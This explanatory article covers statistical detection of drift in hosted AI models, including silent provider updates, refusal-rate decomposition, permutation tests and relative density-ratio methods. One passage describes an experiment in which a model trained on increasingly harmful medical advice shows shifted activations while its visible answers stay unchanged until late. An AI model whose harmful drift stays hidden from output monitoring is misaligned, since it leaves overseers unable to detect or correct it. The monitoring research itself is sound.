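# Detecting Drift in Deployed AI Models with Density Ratios and Two-Sample Tests

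## What does it mean for a deployed model's behavior to drift?

A deployed AI model is a trained model that people or other programs use for real work, usually by sending requests to a company that runs it. Drift is a change over time in how the model behaves, in the requests it receives, or in what counts as a right answer. To detect drift, an analyst can take one sample of data from a period when everything seemed normal and another from now, and test whether both could have come from the same distribution. Statisticians call this a two-sample test. A related method estimates a density ratio, which is how many times as common each kind of data is in one period as in the other.

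Companies that host models change them often and do not always announce it. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, define a silent update as a change that materially affects what users experience without matching public disclosure. The company may change the model's weights, for instance through quantization, which stores them at lower numerical precision to save money. It may also change the hidden instructions that precede each conversation, the safety filters, or the rules that route a request to one model or another. A name can stay the same through many such changes. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for ten documented releases over nineteen months. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) calls the replacement of the model behind a name "product drift", and a change in how the same model is delivered "version drift". Abraham and Bucknall concede that they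 cannot directly tell which of the two has happened when they observe a closed service from outside.

### Inputs, outputs and correct answers

A language model draws its answer to a prompt at random, with some answers far more likely than others, so it is natural to describe the model as a conditional distribution P(y | x), the probability of each output y given the input x. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) adds a second distribution, π(x), for how often each prompt occurs. A log of prompts and answers is then a sample from the product π(x)P(y | x), and either factor can change.

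If π changes, the inputs have shifted. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) gives the example of a business that makes predictions about its customers from socio-economic data while its customer base slowly changes. The mix of chatbot requests changes within each week. Anthropic (2026) reported in June that personal use of its Claude models rises from around 35% of chats on weekdays to just under 50% on weekends, and that on April 14, just before the US tax deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. The mix also changes over months. In an earlier report, Anthropic (2026) found that coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations on Claude.ai between November 2025 and February 2026, partly because some students were on winter break. A monitor that compares chats from a Tuesday with chats from a Saturday will therefore find a difference even if the model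 has not changed.

If P(y | x) moves, the model, or something in the system around it, gives different outputs for the same inputs.

The third change doesn't show up in the log. If a country changes a tax rule, for example, the model may keep giving last year's answer, which is now wrong. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) calls this "concept drift" and calls a shift in the inputs "data drift". *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) uses "concept drift" more broadly, for any change in the joint distribution of inputs and correct labels. That includes a pure shift in inputs, which others call "virtual drift", as Lu, Liu and colleagues note in that paper. In that older literature, y stands for the correct answer because the usual concern was that the world would change while the model stayed fixed, but a hosted model can change too.

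### A refusal rate that rises on its own

Suppose a chatbot receives only household questions, of which it refuses 1%, and computer security questions, of which it refuses 21%. In March, security questions make up 10% of traffic, so the overall refusal rate is 0.90 × 1% + 0.10 × 21% = 3%. In April, a large hack is in the news and security questions rise to 30% of traffic. The overall refusal rate rises to 0.70 × 1% + 0.30 × 21% = 7%, more than double the March rate, even though the model has not changed.

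The overall refusal rate would also be 7% if the mix of questions stayed the same as in March but the company tightened a filter, making the chatbot refuse 61% of security questions. You can't tell from the overall rate alone which change occurred. To find out, the company can use a fixed prompt set, sending the same 100 household and 100 security questions in both months.

| | March | April, only the mix changed | April, only the model changed |
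|---|---|---|---|
| Security questions in live traffic | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| Refusals among household questions | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Refusals among security questions | 21% | 21% | 61% |
| Refusals in live traffic | 3% | 7% | 7% |
| Refusals on the fixed prompt set | 11% | 11% | 31% |

The two causes can also cancel each other out. If security questions fall to 5% of traffic while the refusal rate on them rises to 41%, the overall rate stays at 3%, and a dashboard that tracks only that rate shows no change.

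An operator who has only the live logs can still split the change, with more work. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, do it for a rise in a model's errors, and the same algebra works for refusals. Let R_P(x) and R_Q(x) be the refusal rates on prompts of kind x in the old and new periods, and let S be a shared mix of prompts, one that puts most weight on kinds common in both periods. Then

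$$\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_P[R_P]=\big(\mathbb{E}_S[R_P]-\mathbb{E}_P[R_P]\big)+\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q-R_P]+\big(\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]\big).$$

The outer terms measure the effect of changing the mix while the model stays fixed, and the middle term measures the effect of changing the model on the mix S. Cai and colleagues make S proportional to pq/(p+q), where p and q are the old and new frequencies. In the first April story, this gives 84% household and 16% security questions, and the chatbot refuses 4.2% of them. The rise of 4 points therefore splits into 1.2 + 0 + 2.8, so the change in mix accounts for all of it. The model comparison is limited to kinds of questions that appear in both months, because a kind that nobody asked in March has no old refusal rate.

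The fixed prompt set avoids this problem, and the approach has worked well outside language models. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Did the Model Change?*, ran twelve standard datasets through commercial speech, sentiment and facial-emotion services in spring 2020 and again in spring 2021. Accuracy changed by more than one percentage point in 12 of 36 pairings of service and dataset. Since the data had stayed the same, the services must have changed. Chen and colleagues also point out that the usual drift detectors cannot detect these changes because they track statistics of the input data.

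The choice of what to measure on the fixed set also matters, because two versions can refuse equally often but refuse different prompts. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language-model systems safely, therefore counts the share of requests on which two consecutive versions produce different types of outcome, such as answering, abstaining or escalating to a human. This measure catches changes that cancel out in the total, but it misses changes to an answer when the outcome type stays the same. Even an unchanged model is unlikely to score exactly zero, because its answers vary from run to run. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites an earlier study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which repeated queries to the same version produced answers that disagreed 2.8% and 7.0% of the time.

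### Watching traffic and sending probes

An operator can monitor passively by reading users' requests and the model's answers. This covers the prompts that matter to real users, but it mixes the two causes, as the refusal example shows. An outside user can't see other people's traffic and has to monitor actively, by sending probe prompts to an endpoint (the address of a hosted model) and saving the replies. An operator can do this too. Because the probe prompts stay the same, a systematic difference in the replies points to the model or the system around it. However, probes cover only the prompts on the list, and Abraham and Bucknall warn that a provider could optimize for a known list while behavior drifts elsewhere. They also count six of nine major providers whose terms of service restrict benchmarking or competitive use in ways that may discourage such checks.

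| Observer | Prompts in view | What comes back | Internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside user, text only | Own probes | Answers | None |
| Outside user of an endpoint with log probabilities | Own probes | Answers, plus scores for the likeliest tokens | None |
| Company that builds on another firm's model | Its own customers' traffic, plus probes | Answers and logs, sometimes log probabilities | None |
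| Developer that runs its own model | All traffic, plus probes | Everything | Weights and activations |

Writers on access often call these levels black-box, grey-box and white-box, but "grey-box" has no settled meaning, so it is safer to name the data available. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) applies the term to a company that holds prompts and serving logs but not the weights. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) uses it for limited access to internal quantities such as log probabilities or activations.

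A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before writing each one, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the logarithm of that probability is the token's log probability. Text shows only which token was chosen, while log probabilities also show how likely the alternatives were. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found that 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, return log probabilities, for between 5 and 20 tokens at a time. These values vary even between identical requests, because a server processes requests in batches that affect one another and may send the next request to different hardware. An auditor therefore can't detect drift just by checking whether the values have changed.

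A model's internal activations can reveal drift that is not visible in its answers. Kaplan trained a small reasoning model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice, a growing share of which was subtly harmful. The model's activations shifted steadily with that share, but its answers did not until the share reached 90%. When Kaplan switched off the step-by-step reasoning before each answer, the answers shifted steadily too. An outside user who tested only the default setting, with reasoning on, would have missed most of this drift.

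### The vocabulary of a test

The reference sample is data from a period when the model or its traffic was presumably in a known state. The current sample is data collected now. A test measures the evidence against the null hypothesis that both samples came from the same distribution.

A test can report a change when there is none, or it can miss a real change. The probability of the first error is the test's false alarm rate, which statisticians call the type I error rate. Power is the probability that the test detects a real change. Analysts usually fix the false alarm rate first, often at 5%, and then look for the test with the most power. The 5% applies to a single test, so a monitor that repeats the test every hour has a much higher chance of raising at least one false alarm.

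Kaplan asks how to interpret a study in which a model's rate of misaligned answers rose from 0.4% to 0.9%. The answer depends on the sample size. With 1,000 independent answers in each sample, the rise is from 4 misaligned answers to 9, and an unchanged model would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in four. With 10,000 in each, the rise is from 40 to 90, which chance would almost never produce. The shift is the same in both cases, but only the larger samples give good power to detect it.

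"One time in four" is a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis holds. A permutation test computes it by shuffling the labels "reference" and "current" among the answers. Suppose three reference answers are 40, 42 and 44 words long, and three current answers are 50, 52 and 54, so the averages differ by 10 words. If nothing has changed, the labels are arbitrary, and all 20 ways of splitting the six numbers into two groups of three were equally likely. Only two give a gap of 10 or more, the observed split and the same split with the labels swapped, so the p-value is 2/20 = 0.10. At a 5% threshold, the test does not detect a change, even though the two groups do not overlap. With four answers in each group and still no overlap, the p-value would be 2/70, or about 0.03, and the test would detect a change.

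Real samples can be split in too many ways to list, so a program draws B splits at random and counts how many give a difference S⁽ᵇ⁾ at least as large as the observed difference S. Chauvin and colleagues divide that count by B to estimate the p-value. If 20 of 1,000 splits meet this condition, the estimate is 0.02.

The method assumes nothing about the shape of the data, but it does require that the shuffled items be interchangeable. Six paraphrases of one question are not independent pieces of evidence, so Kaplan, who uses such paraphrases, resamples whole questions. Shuffling should also keep all the paraphrases of a question together.

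Researchers who compare detectors often want a measure that doesn't depend on a particular threshold, such as ROC AUC. This is the probability that a detector gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If three unchanged models score 1, 2 and 4 and three changed ones score 3, 5 and 6, the changed model scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the ROC AUC is 0.89. Even when the ROC AUC is high, an operator still needs another way to choose the threshold for an alarm.

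Average word counts are easy to compare, but comparing the meanings of texts requires a numerical representation, such as an embedding. An embedding is a vector, often of hundreds or thousands of numbers, that a neural network computes from a text or image so that similar items lie near one another. A test can then compare two sets of embeddings. Abraham and Bucknall suggest shifts in the embeddings of answers to fixed prompts as one possible trigger for a duty to update documentation. The choice of representation matters because, as Lu and colleagues note, drift may not show in the features an analyst has picked.

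### A detected difference is not yet a harm

A small p-value means that the two samples probably differ, but it doesn't show whether anyone is worse off. An update that fixes a bug changes the outputs, and so does one that breaks a customer's software. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) argues that alarms should depend on whether a shift is harmful or benign, rather than on whether it is in the inputs or the labels.

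Separating harmful shifts from benign ones requires measuring an outcome. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a study of models that make predictions from tables of data, uses accuracy. With 1,280 test cases, it labels a shift harmful if accuracy falls by more than about 4.8 percentage points, the most that sampling noise would plausibly explain, and benign if the change is smaller. It then counts an alarm on a benign shift as a false alarm. In statistical testing, the same alarm would be correct, because the data did shift. How well a detector scores can therefore depend heavily on which definition of false alarm is used.

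Accuracy is also only one possible measure. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) lists others that matter to companies building on someone else's model, such as whether the model refuses requests it used to fulfill and whether other programs can still read its output. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, judge the model's behavior within the application, where people can see whether users still finish their tasks.

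A test that detects no change doesn't prove that the model's answers are still correct, either. After the tax rule changes, the prompts and answers may look the same as before. A two-sample test on them would then correctly find no difference, even though the advice is now wrong. Only new correct answers, from a person or another trusted source, would reveal the error.

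## How does the relative density ratio turn two samples into a change score?

A permutation test needs one number that measures how far apart two samples are. In the word-count example, that number was the difference between two averages. It would miss a chatbot that starts giving very short answers half the time and very long ones the other half, because the average stays the same. A density ratio detects such a change. Let p(x) be the probability density of the current data at a point x, and p′(x) that of the reference data. The ratio r(x) = p(x)/p′(x) equals 1 everywhere if nothing has changed. It is above 1 where data have become more common and below 1 where they have become rarer. A change score averages how far r(x) is from 1.

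### Why estimate the ratio directly

Estimating p and p′ separately and then dividing p by p′ magnifies errors where p′ is small. If a behavior's true reference frequency is 0.001 but the estimate is 0.0005, the ratio is twice as large as it should be. Estimating a density also takes a lot of data when x has many coordinates, because even a large sample leaves most of the space empty.

Liu, Yamada and colleagues (2012) argue in *Change-Point Detection in Time-Series Data by Relative Density-Ratio Estimation* that the ratio of two densities is easier to estimate than the densities themselves. Knowing both densities is enough to calculate their ratio, but different pairs of densities can have the same ratio. For example, 0.2/0.1 and 0.02/0.01 both equal 2. They cite Vladimir Vapnik's advice not to solve a harder problem on the way to an easier one.

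In *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues tested the idea on two Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions whose centers lay one unit apart along the first coordinate. Each density depends on every coordinate, but their ratio, exp(x₁ − ½), depends only on the first. They drew 100 points from one distribution and 1,000 from the other. As they raised the number of coordinates from 1 to 20, the error from dividing two separate density estimates rose sharply. Direct methods with well-chosen settings made smaller errors. This is a favorable case, though, because the ratio of two densities can be as complicated as either density.

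### Fitting the ratio to two samples

The method that Sugiyama and colleagues proposed is KLIEP, the Kullback-Leibler importance estimation procedure. It models the ratio as a sum of bumps:

$$g(x)=\sum_{\ell}\theta_\ell K(x,x_\ell),\qquad K(x,x_\ell)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-x_\ell\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

Each Gaussian kernel is a bump with a height θ_ℓ, a width σ, and a center x_ℓ taken from the current sample. The centers come from that sample because the ratio is largest where current data are plentiful and reference data are scarce, and approximating a function takes more kernels where its values are large.

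If g is correct, g(x)p′(x) is the same as p(x). KLIEP therefore looks for the heights that minimize the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of mismatch between distributions, from p to gp′:

$$\int p\log\frac{p}{g\,p'}\,dx=\int p\log\frac{p}{p'}\,dx-\int p\log g\,dx.$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the heights, so we only need to choose heights that maximize the average of log g over the current sample. The average of g over the reference sample must be 1, so that gp′ is a proper density, and no height may be negative. The change score is the resulting average of log g over the current sample. The problem has no spurious local optima, but because of the logarithm, a program has to approach the solution in many small steps.

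Kanamori, Hido and Sugiyama (2009), in *A Least-squares Approach to Direct Importance Estimation*, removed those steps by using a squared error. Their method is uLSIF, unconstrained least-squares importance fitting. It minimizes

$$J=\tfrac12\int (g-r)^2p'\,dx=\tfrac12\int g^2p'\,dx-\int g\,p\,dx+\text{constant}.$$

The true ratio r is unknown, but r multiplied by p′ is just p, so r drops out of the middle term. Both remaining integrals are averages that the two samples can supply. With n current points x_i and n′ reference points x′_j, the task becomes

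$$\min_\theta\ \tfrac12\theta^\top\hat H\theta-\hat h^\top\theta+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\theta^\top\theta,$$

$$\hat H_{\ell\ell'}=\frac1{n'}\sum_{j}K(x'_j,x_\ell)K(x'_j,x_{\ell'}),\qquad \hat h_\ell=\frac1n\sum_i K(x_i,x_\ell).$$

The vector ĥ records how much of the current sample lies near each center. The matrix Ĥ records how much of the reference sample lies near each pair of centers. The last term, with its penalty λ, discourages very tall bumps. Setting the derivative to zero gives the solution in one line:

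$$\hat\theta=(\hat H+\lambda I)^{-1}\hat h.$$

A computer finds the heights by solving a single system of linear equations. This can make some heights negative, although a true ratio is never negative. Kanamori and colleagues set those heights to zero afterwards.

Sugiyama, Suzuki and Kanamori later put KLIEP, least-squares fitting and logistic regression into a single framework, in which the methods differ in how they penalize a mismatch between the true ratio and the modeled ratio.

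The formula for θ̂ requires choosing the kernel width σ and the penalty λ, and both affect the estimate. Kanamori and colleagues show that a narrow kernel gives a spiky estimate and a wide one flattens the peak of the true ratio. A program chooses the settings by cross-validation. It splits each sample into five parts, fits θ on four, and computes J on the fifth, leaving out the constant and the penalty. It repeats this with each part held out and keeps the pair of settings with the lowest average loss. Liu and colleagues try five widths, from 0.6 to 1.4 times the median distance between data points, and five penalties, from 0.001 to 10. Estimating one ratio therefore means solving 125 small linear systems, five for each of the 25 pairs. For uLSIF, Kanamori and colleagues derived an exact formula for leave-one-out cross-validation, which holds out one point from each sample at a time. The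 formula takes roughly as much computation as one fit.

### Capping the ratio

Suppose a chatbot feeds its output to another program. In the reference period it answers 90% of requests, refuses 9.9%, and returns broken output that the program can't read for 0.1%. In the current period the shares are 85%, 10% and 5%. The plain ratio for broken output is 0.05/0.001 = 50.

The rise is real, but the figure of 50 rests on one reference request in a thousand. With continuous data the problem gets worse, because the ratio of two Gaussian densities can grow without limit. Yamada, Suzuki and colleagues (2011), in *Relative Density-Ratio Estimation for Robust Distribution Comparison*, therefore mix some of the numerator into the denominator:

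$$r_\alpha(x)=\frac{p(x)}{q_\alpha(x)},\qquad q_\alpha(x)=\alpha p(x)+(1-\alpha)p'(x),\qquad 0\le\alpha<1.$$

The relative ratio equals the plain ratio when α is 0. For any larger α, it cannot exceed 1/α, because the denominator is always at least αp(x). At α = 0.1 the cap is 10, and the relative ratio for broken output is 0.05/(0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.001), or about 8.5.

The method for estimating this ratio is RuLSIF, relative uLSIF. It uses the same kernels and the same one-line solution. Only the matrix changes, because it now averages over the mixture:

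$$\hat H_{\ell\ell'}=\frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_i K(x_i,x_\ell)K(x_i,x_{\ell'})+\frac{1-\alpha}{n'}\sum_j K(x'_j,x_\ell)K(x'_j,x_{\ell'}).$$

In the chatbot example, we can replace the Gaussian bumps with three kernels, one per behavior, each equal to 1 for its own behavior and 0 for the others. Then Ĥ has the mixture frequencies on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, ĥ holds the current frequencies, and each height is p/(q_α + λ). With no penalty, the heights are exactly the relative ratios. The penalty reduces the heights of rare behaviors most. With λ = 0.01, the height for broken output falls from 8.5 to 3.1, while the height for answers falls only from 0.95 to 0.94.

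To get a single score, Yamada and colleagues use the relative Pearson divergence, which is half the average squared deviation of the ratio from 1:

$$\mathrm{PE}_\alpha=\tfrac12\int q_\alpha(x)\,\big(r_\alpha(x)-1\big)^2\,dx.$$

| Behavior | Reference | Current | Plain ratio | Relative ratio, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 0.900 | 0.850 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Refuses | 0.099 | 0.100 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
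| Broken output | 0.001 | 0.050 | 50 | 8.5 |
| **Pearson divergence** | | | **1.20** | **0.17** |

Broken output accounts for nearly all of both totals. It contributes ½ × 0.001 × 49² = 1.20 in the plain case and ½ × 0.0059 × 7.47² ≈ 0.165 in the relative case.

With real samples, nobody knows r_α, so a program plugs the fitted ratio ĝ into an equivalent expression:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{PE}}_\alpha=-\frac{\alpha}{2n}\sum_i\hat g(x_i)^2-\frac{1-\alpha}{2n'}\sum_j\hat g(x'_j)^2+\frac1n\sum_i\hat g(x_i)-\frac12.$$

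Apart from the final ½, this expression is the fitting loss with its sign reversed. If the averages were exact, it would equal the true divergence minus half the mean squared error of ĝ. Errors in the estimated ratio therefore make the score understate the change, but only slightly when the errors are small. Yamada and colleagues also give a simpler estimate, which is half the average of ĝ over the current sample, minus ½. It can do slightly better when both the sample and α are small, but it converges more slowly as the samples grow.

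Liu and colleagues omit the factor of ½ when they define the relative divergence but include it in their estimator. Without it, the chatbot would score 0.33 instead of 0.17. Either convention ranks changes in the same order, but an alarm threshold copied from one to the other would be off by a factor of two.

### What the cap buys and what it hides

Suppose the operator estimates the chatbot's reference frequencies from 1,000 requests. On average, one of them produces broken output, but by chance a sample will contain none about 37% of the time, one about 37%, and two about 18%. With the current share of broken outputs fixed at 5%, the scores are as follows.

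| Broken outputs among 1,000 reference requests | Plain ratio | Plain divergence | Relative ratio | Relative divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | infinite | 10 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 50 | 1.20 | 8.5 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 25 | 0.58 | 7.4 | 0.14 |

One request more or less can halve the plain score or make it infinite, while the relative score moves by about a fifth.

Yamada and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the penalty shrinks at a suitable rate, the main part of the estimate's error is proportional to the ratio's largest value divided by √n, where n is the size of the smaller sample. The relative ratio always has a largest value, but the plain ratio may not. If the two distributions are identical, the main part vanishes and the error falls almost as fast as 1/n, which is useful in monitoring because most comparisons involve no drift. They also show that, if the model can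 represent the true ratio and there is no penalty, the variance of the estimate in large samples doesn't depend on the model's complexity.

These results explain why a cap helps, but their upper bound on the variance is too loose to use as an error bar. For α = 0.1 and 50 points per sample, the bound's leading terms can reach 43, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 6.6. The relative divergence itself can't exceed 4.5 at that α.

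The cap also discards information. If broken output had been ten times rarer in the reference period, the plain ratio would be 500, but the relative ratio would rise only from 8.5 to 9.8. An entirely new behavior adds at most ε(1−α)²/(2α) to the divergence, where ε is its current share. At α = 0.1 that is about 4ε, so a dangerous answer that now appears in one of every thousand requests would add 0.004. An operator worried about one particular rare behavior is better off counting it directly. The score also levels off when the two distributions barely overlap, and ratio estimates have further problems in that case.

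A larger α gives a smoother ratio that is easier to estimate but closer to 1 everywhere. At α = 0.95 the ratio cannot exceed about 1.05, so a real change can be hard to detect. Yamada and colleagues ran permutation tests at three values of α on ten benchmark datasets, replacing half of one sample with points from another class. On the two-dimensional "banana" dataset, with 100 points per sample, the test missed the change 10% of the time at α = 0, 2% at 0.5 and 17% at 0.95. On a 13-dimensional heart-disease dataset, with 38 points per sample, it missed the change 28% of the time at α = 0, 40% at 0.5 and 62% at 0.95. No value of α was best on every dataset, but the test at α = 0.5 missed fewer changes on six of the ten than a test using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance based on average similarities.

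Some of the apparent power at α = 0 came from extra false alarms. The Pearson divergence depends on the order of the two samples, so the researchers ran the test in both directions and kept the smaller p-value, which makes false alarms more likely. At a nominal 5% significance level, the test raised false alarms in 5% to 15% of runs at α = 0, depending on the dataset, and in 5% to 9% at α = 0.5.

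### Sliding two windows along a time series

Liu and colleagues avoid choosing a direction by adding the two divergences:

$$\text{score}=\mathrm{PE}_\alpha(P\,\|\,P')+\mathrm{PE}_\alpha(P'\,\|\,P).$$

For the chatbot, the divergence is 0.17 with the current data in the numerator and only 0.02 with the reference data there, so the sum is 0.19. A behavior that appears produces a large ratio when the current data is in the numerator, and a behavior that disappears produces one when the reference data is. Liu and colleagues demonstrate this on a random signal whose standard deviation drops from 2 to 1 and later returns to 2. The score rises only at the drop when the earlier window is in the numerator and only at the return when the later window is, so the sum detects both changes.

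Their detector works on a time series, such as the readings of a motion sensor:

1. It joins k = 10 consecutive measurements into one vector, so that a change in rhythm or order can show up as well as a change in level.
2. It takes n = 50 such vectors, each starting one step after the last, as the earlier sample, and the next 50 as the later sample.
3. It fits the relative ratio in both directions with α = 0.1, choosing σ and λ by cross-validation each time, and adds the two divergences.
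4. It moves forward one step and repeats. Peaks in the score mark likely changes.

Each score uses 109 consecutive measurements and requires about 250 cross-validation fits. The detector is retrospective because the score can't peak until a full window of data has been collected after a change. Versions that process data as they arrive use related scores.

Because the windows are adjacent, a slow drift in a deployed model can produce no peak in the score. Each window looks much like the one before it, even after the total change has become large. A fixed reference sample would reveal that change. Neighboring vectors also share nine of their ten measurements, so they aren't interchangeable, and shuffling them one by one would not give a valid permutation test. Liu and colleagues give no p-values, and they describe the extension to hypothesis testing as straightforward but slow to compute.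 Their score ranks moments by how suspicious they look, and the user chooses the alarm threshold.

### What the detector found

Liu and colleagues first simulated series of 5,000 steps with a change every 100 steps. They made the later changes larger than the earlier ones to cover a range of difficulty, and averaged the results over 50 runs.

| What changed in the simulated series | RuLSIF | uLSIF | KLIEP |
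|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | .848 | .763 | .713 |
| Variance | .846 | .806 | .623 |
| Correlation between two variables | .972 | .943 | .904 |
| Frequency of a wave | .844 | .801 | .602 |

The numbers are areas under a curve whose "false positive rate" is the share of alarms that are false. Liu and colleagues divide the false alarms by the total number of alarms, whereas the usual ROC AUC divides them by the number of times nothing had changed. If a detector raises 10 alarms and 8 are correct, the rate is 20%, however long the data went without a change. An alarm counts as correct within 10 steps of a true change, and with changes 100 steps apart, an alarm at a random moment would be correct about 21% of the time. An operator can use the figures to rank the three methods, but not to estimate how often a quiet system would raise an alarm.

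The ranking held when the researchers varied n from 25 to 75 and k from 5 to 15, and α = 0.2 performed much like 0.1. They found no rule for choosing the best n and k.

RuLSIF outscored uLSIF and KLIEP on two sets of real recordings. In ten series from body-worn accelerometers, the task was to find when a person switched between activities such as walking, jogging and climbing stairs. RuLSIF averaged .977, uLSIF .902 and KLIEP .900. The best competitor, which models the signal as the output of a hidden linear system, averaged .944. In ten noisy sound recordings, the task was to find the start and end of speech, and RuLSIF averaged .940, uLSIF .863 and KLIEP .638. The main difference between RuLSIF and uLSIF is the cap on the ratio, so RuLSIF's higher scores are good evidence that the cap helps in practice.

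But the data were low-dimensional. The simulated series had one or two variables, and the researchers reduced the accelerometer's three axes to one number per step, so each vector in that test had 10 entries, far fewer than a typical embedding. The example with the most variables tracked how often ten words, such as "oil" and "bp", appeared on Twitter during the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill. The score peaked around four events, including the arrival of oil on the Louisiana coast and the final capping of the well. The researchers chose the words with the spill in mind and reported no error rates for this example.

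### Classifiers and neural networks as ratio estimators

A classifier trained to tell current data from reference data also estimates the density ratio. Let f(x) be the probability it gives that x is current. With equally large samples, the best possible classifier has f = p/(p + p′), so

$$\frac{f(x)}{1-f(x)}=\frac{p(x)}{p'(x)}.$$

For the chatbot's broken output, f is 0.05/0.051, or about 0.98, and the formula gives the ratio of 50. The classifier's output is also half the relative ratio at α = 0.5, because 2f = p/(½p + ½p′). Any classifier that outputs accurate probabilities can therefore replace the kernels.

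In *Generalization of Change-Point Detection in Time Series Data*, Hushchyn and Ustyuzhanin (2020) tried this with small neural networks and with boosted decision trees, which add up the outputs of many small trees. They trained each kind of model in two ways, as a classifier and as a direct estimate of the relative ratio using RuLSIF's squared loss. They fitted the model on half of each window and computed the score on the other half, so a model couldn't score high just by memorizing its training data.

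| Method | Simulated mean | Simulated variance | Simulated frequency | Starlight | Earthquake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RuLSIF with kernels | .867 | .760 | .843 | .844 | .971 |
| Trees, classifier | .960 | .895 | .930 | .950 | .980 |
| Trees, RuLSIF loss | .954 | .892 | .919 | .940 | .978 |
| Network, classifier | .951 | .816 | .933 | .943 | .971 |
| Network, RuLSIF loss | .950 | .833 | .941 | .825 | .942 |

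These are ordinary ROC AUCs computed over time steps, so they aren't comparable with Liu and colleagues' figures. The starlight data came from the Kepler space telescope and show a star dimming as a planet passes in front of it. The trees beat kernel RuLSIF on all five datasets. The network with the RuLSIF loss did worse than kernel RuLSIF on both real datasets, although the paper's general conclusion is that the new methods outperform the old ones.

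Hushchyn and Ustyuzhanin attribute the trees' advantage to a column of pure noise they added to some of the simulated data. A Gaussian kernel measures distance across all columns, so the noise distorts every comparison, while a tree can ignore the column. That can't be the whole explanation, because the trees also did better on the frequency data, which had no such column. The baseline may also have been weak, because it used only 10 kernels, whereas Liu and colleagues placed one on every point in the window. The comparison also used much longer windows, with 500 vectors each for most datasets and 200 for starlight.

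Deeper networks have had mixed results. In *Deep density ratio estimation for change point detection*, Khan, Marcuse and Yener (2019) looked for the start of epileptic seizures in 121 recordings of brain activity. They trained networks on 80% of the recordings, using the opening part of each as reference data, and tested them on the rest. The best was a convolutional network that worked on a time-frequency transform of the signal instead of hand-made features. Its median error was 16 seconds, compared with 25 for a plainer network that used 396 hand-made features and 31 to 42 for the kernel methods and several sliding-window methods. But the plainer network's error was 51 to 52 seconds when the researchers trained it with either of two other objectives, one of them the least-squares loss. The deep models' results also varied widely between resamplings of the data.

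The loss that worked best for Khan and colleagues trains the network to raise the average of log f on the later data and lower it on the reference data, where f is now the network's estimate of the ratio. Without the penalties on the network's weights, this loss would have no minimum, because it would keep falling as f grew where the later data are denser and shrank where they are sparser. The output can separate the two periods well, as the seizure results suggest, but it shouldn't be treated as a calibrated ratio or used to compute the Pearson divergence.

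A simpler score uses only the classifier's accuracy. *Neural Total Variation Distance Estimators for Changepoint Detection in News Data* (Zsolnai, Lörch and Arnold, 2025) trains a classifier to distinguish articles published before and after a date, then computes 1 minus twice the error rate. For the best possible classifier, this equals the total variation distance, which is half the average of |r(x) − 1| under the reference distribution. The plain Pearson divergence has the same form but squares r(x) − 1 instead of taking its absolute value, which makes a large difference for rare behaviors. The chatbot's total variation distance is only 0.05, so even the best possible classifier would be right just 52.5% of the time, and the score would barely reflect the rise in broken output.

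Zsolnai and colleagues applied the method to embeddings of about 197,000 articles from *The Guardian*, using logistic regression, a simple classifier, and 180-day windows. In each yearly dataset, they counted the days between the highest score and the nearest event on a public list of major historical events. The average gap was 39 days, compared with 59 for a method that tracks the mix of topics and 111 for a random date. The topic method did slightly better when they inserted an artificial switch of subject into articles written by GPT-3.5, with an average error of 0.5 days compared with 0.9. Changes in the real news were less clear-cut than this sudden switch, which is the kind of change a topic model measures directly.

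## What other tests compare two samples, and how do they relate to the density ratio?

A permutation test works with any score that measures how far apart two samples are, not only the Pearson divergence. Most alternatives are also functions of the density ratio, but many smooth it first. The amount of smoothing largely determines whether a test is better at detecting a small shift across all the data or a rare new behavior.

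### Tests on a single number

The simplest tests need one number per item, such as the length of an answer. For every possible length, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test computes the share of answers in each sample that are at or below that length, and its statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. If a chatbot switches from medium-length answers to an even mix of very short and very long ones, the gap is 0.5, even if the average stays the same.

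Simple tests can perform as well as more complex ones on one-dimensional data. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) compared samples from a normal distribution with samples from a heavier-tailed one with the same mean and variance. The Kuiper test, a variant of Kolmogorov–Smirnov, detected the difference most often, slightly ahead of a neural network. The Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney test did worst because it compares average ranks, which were equal.

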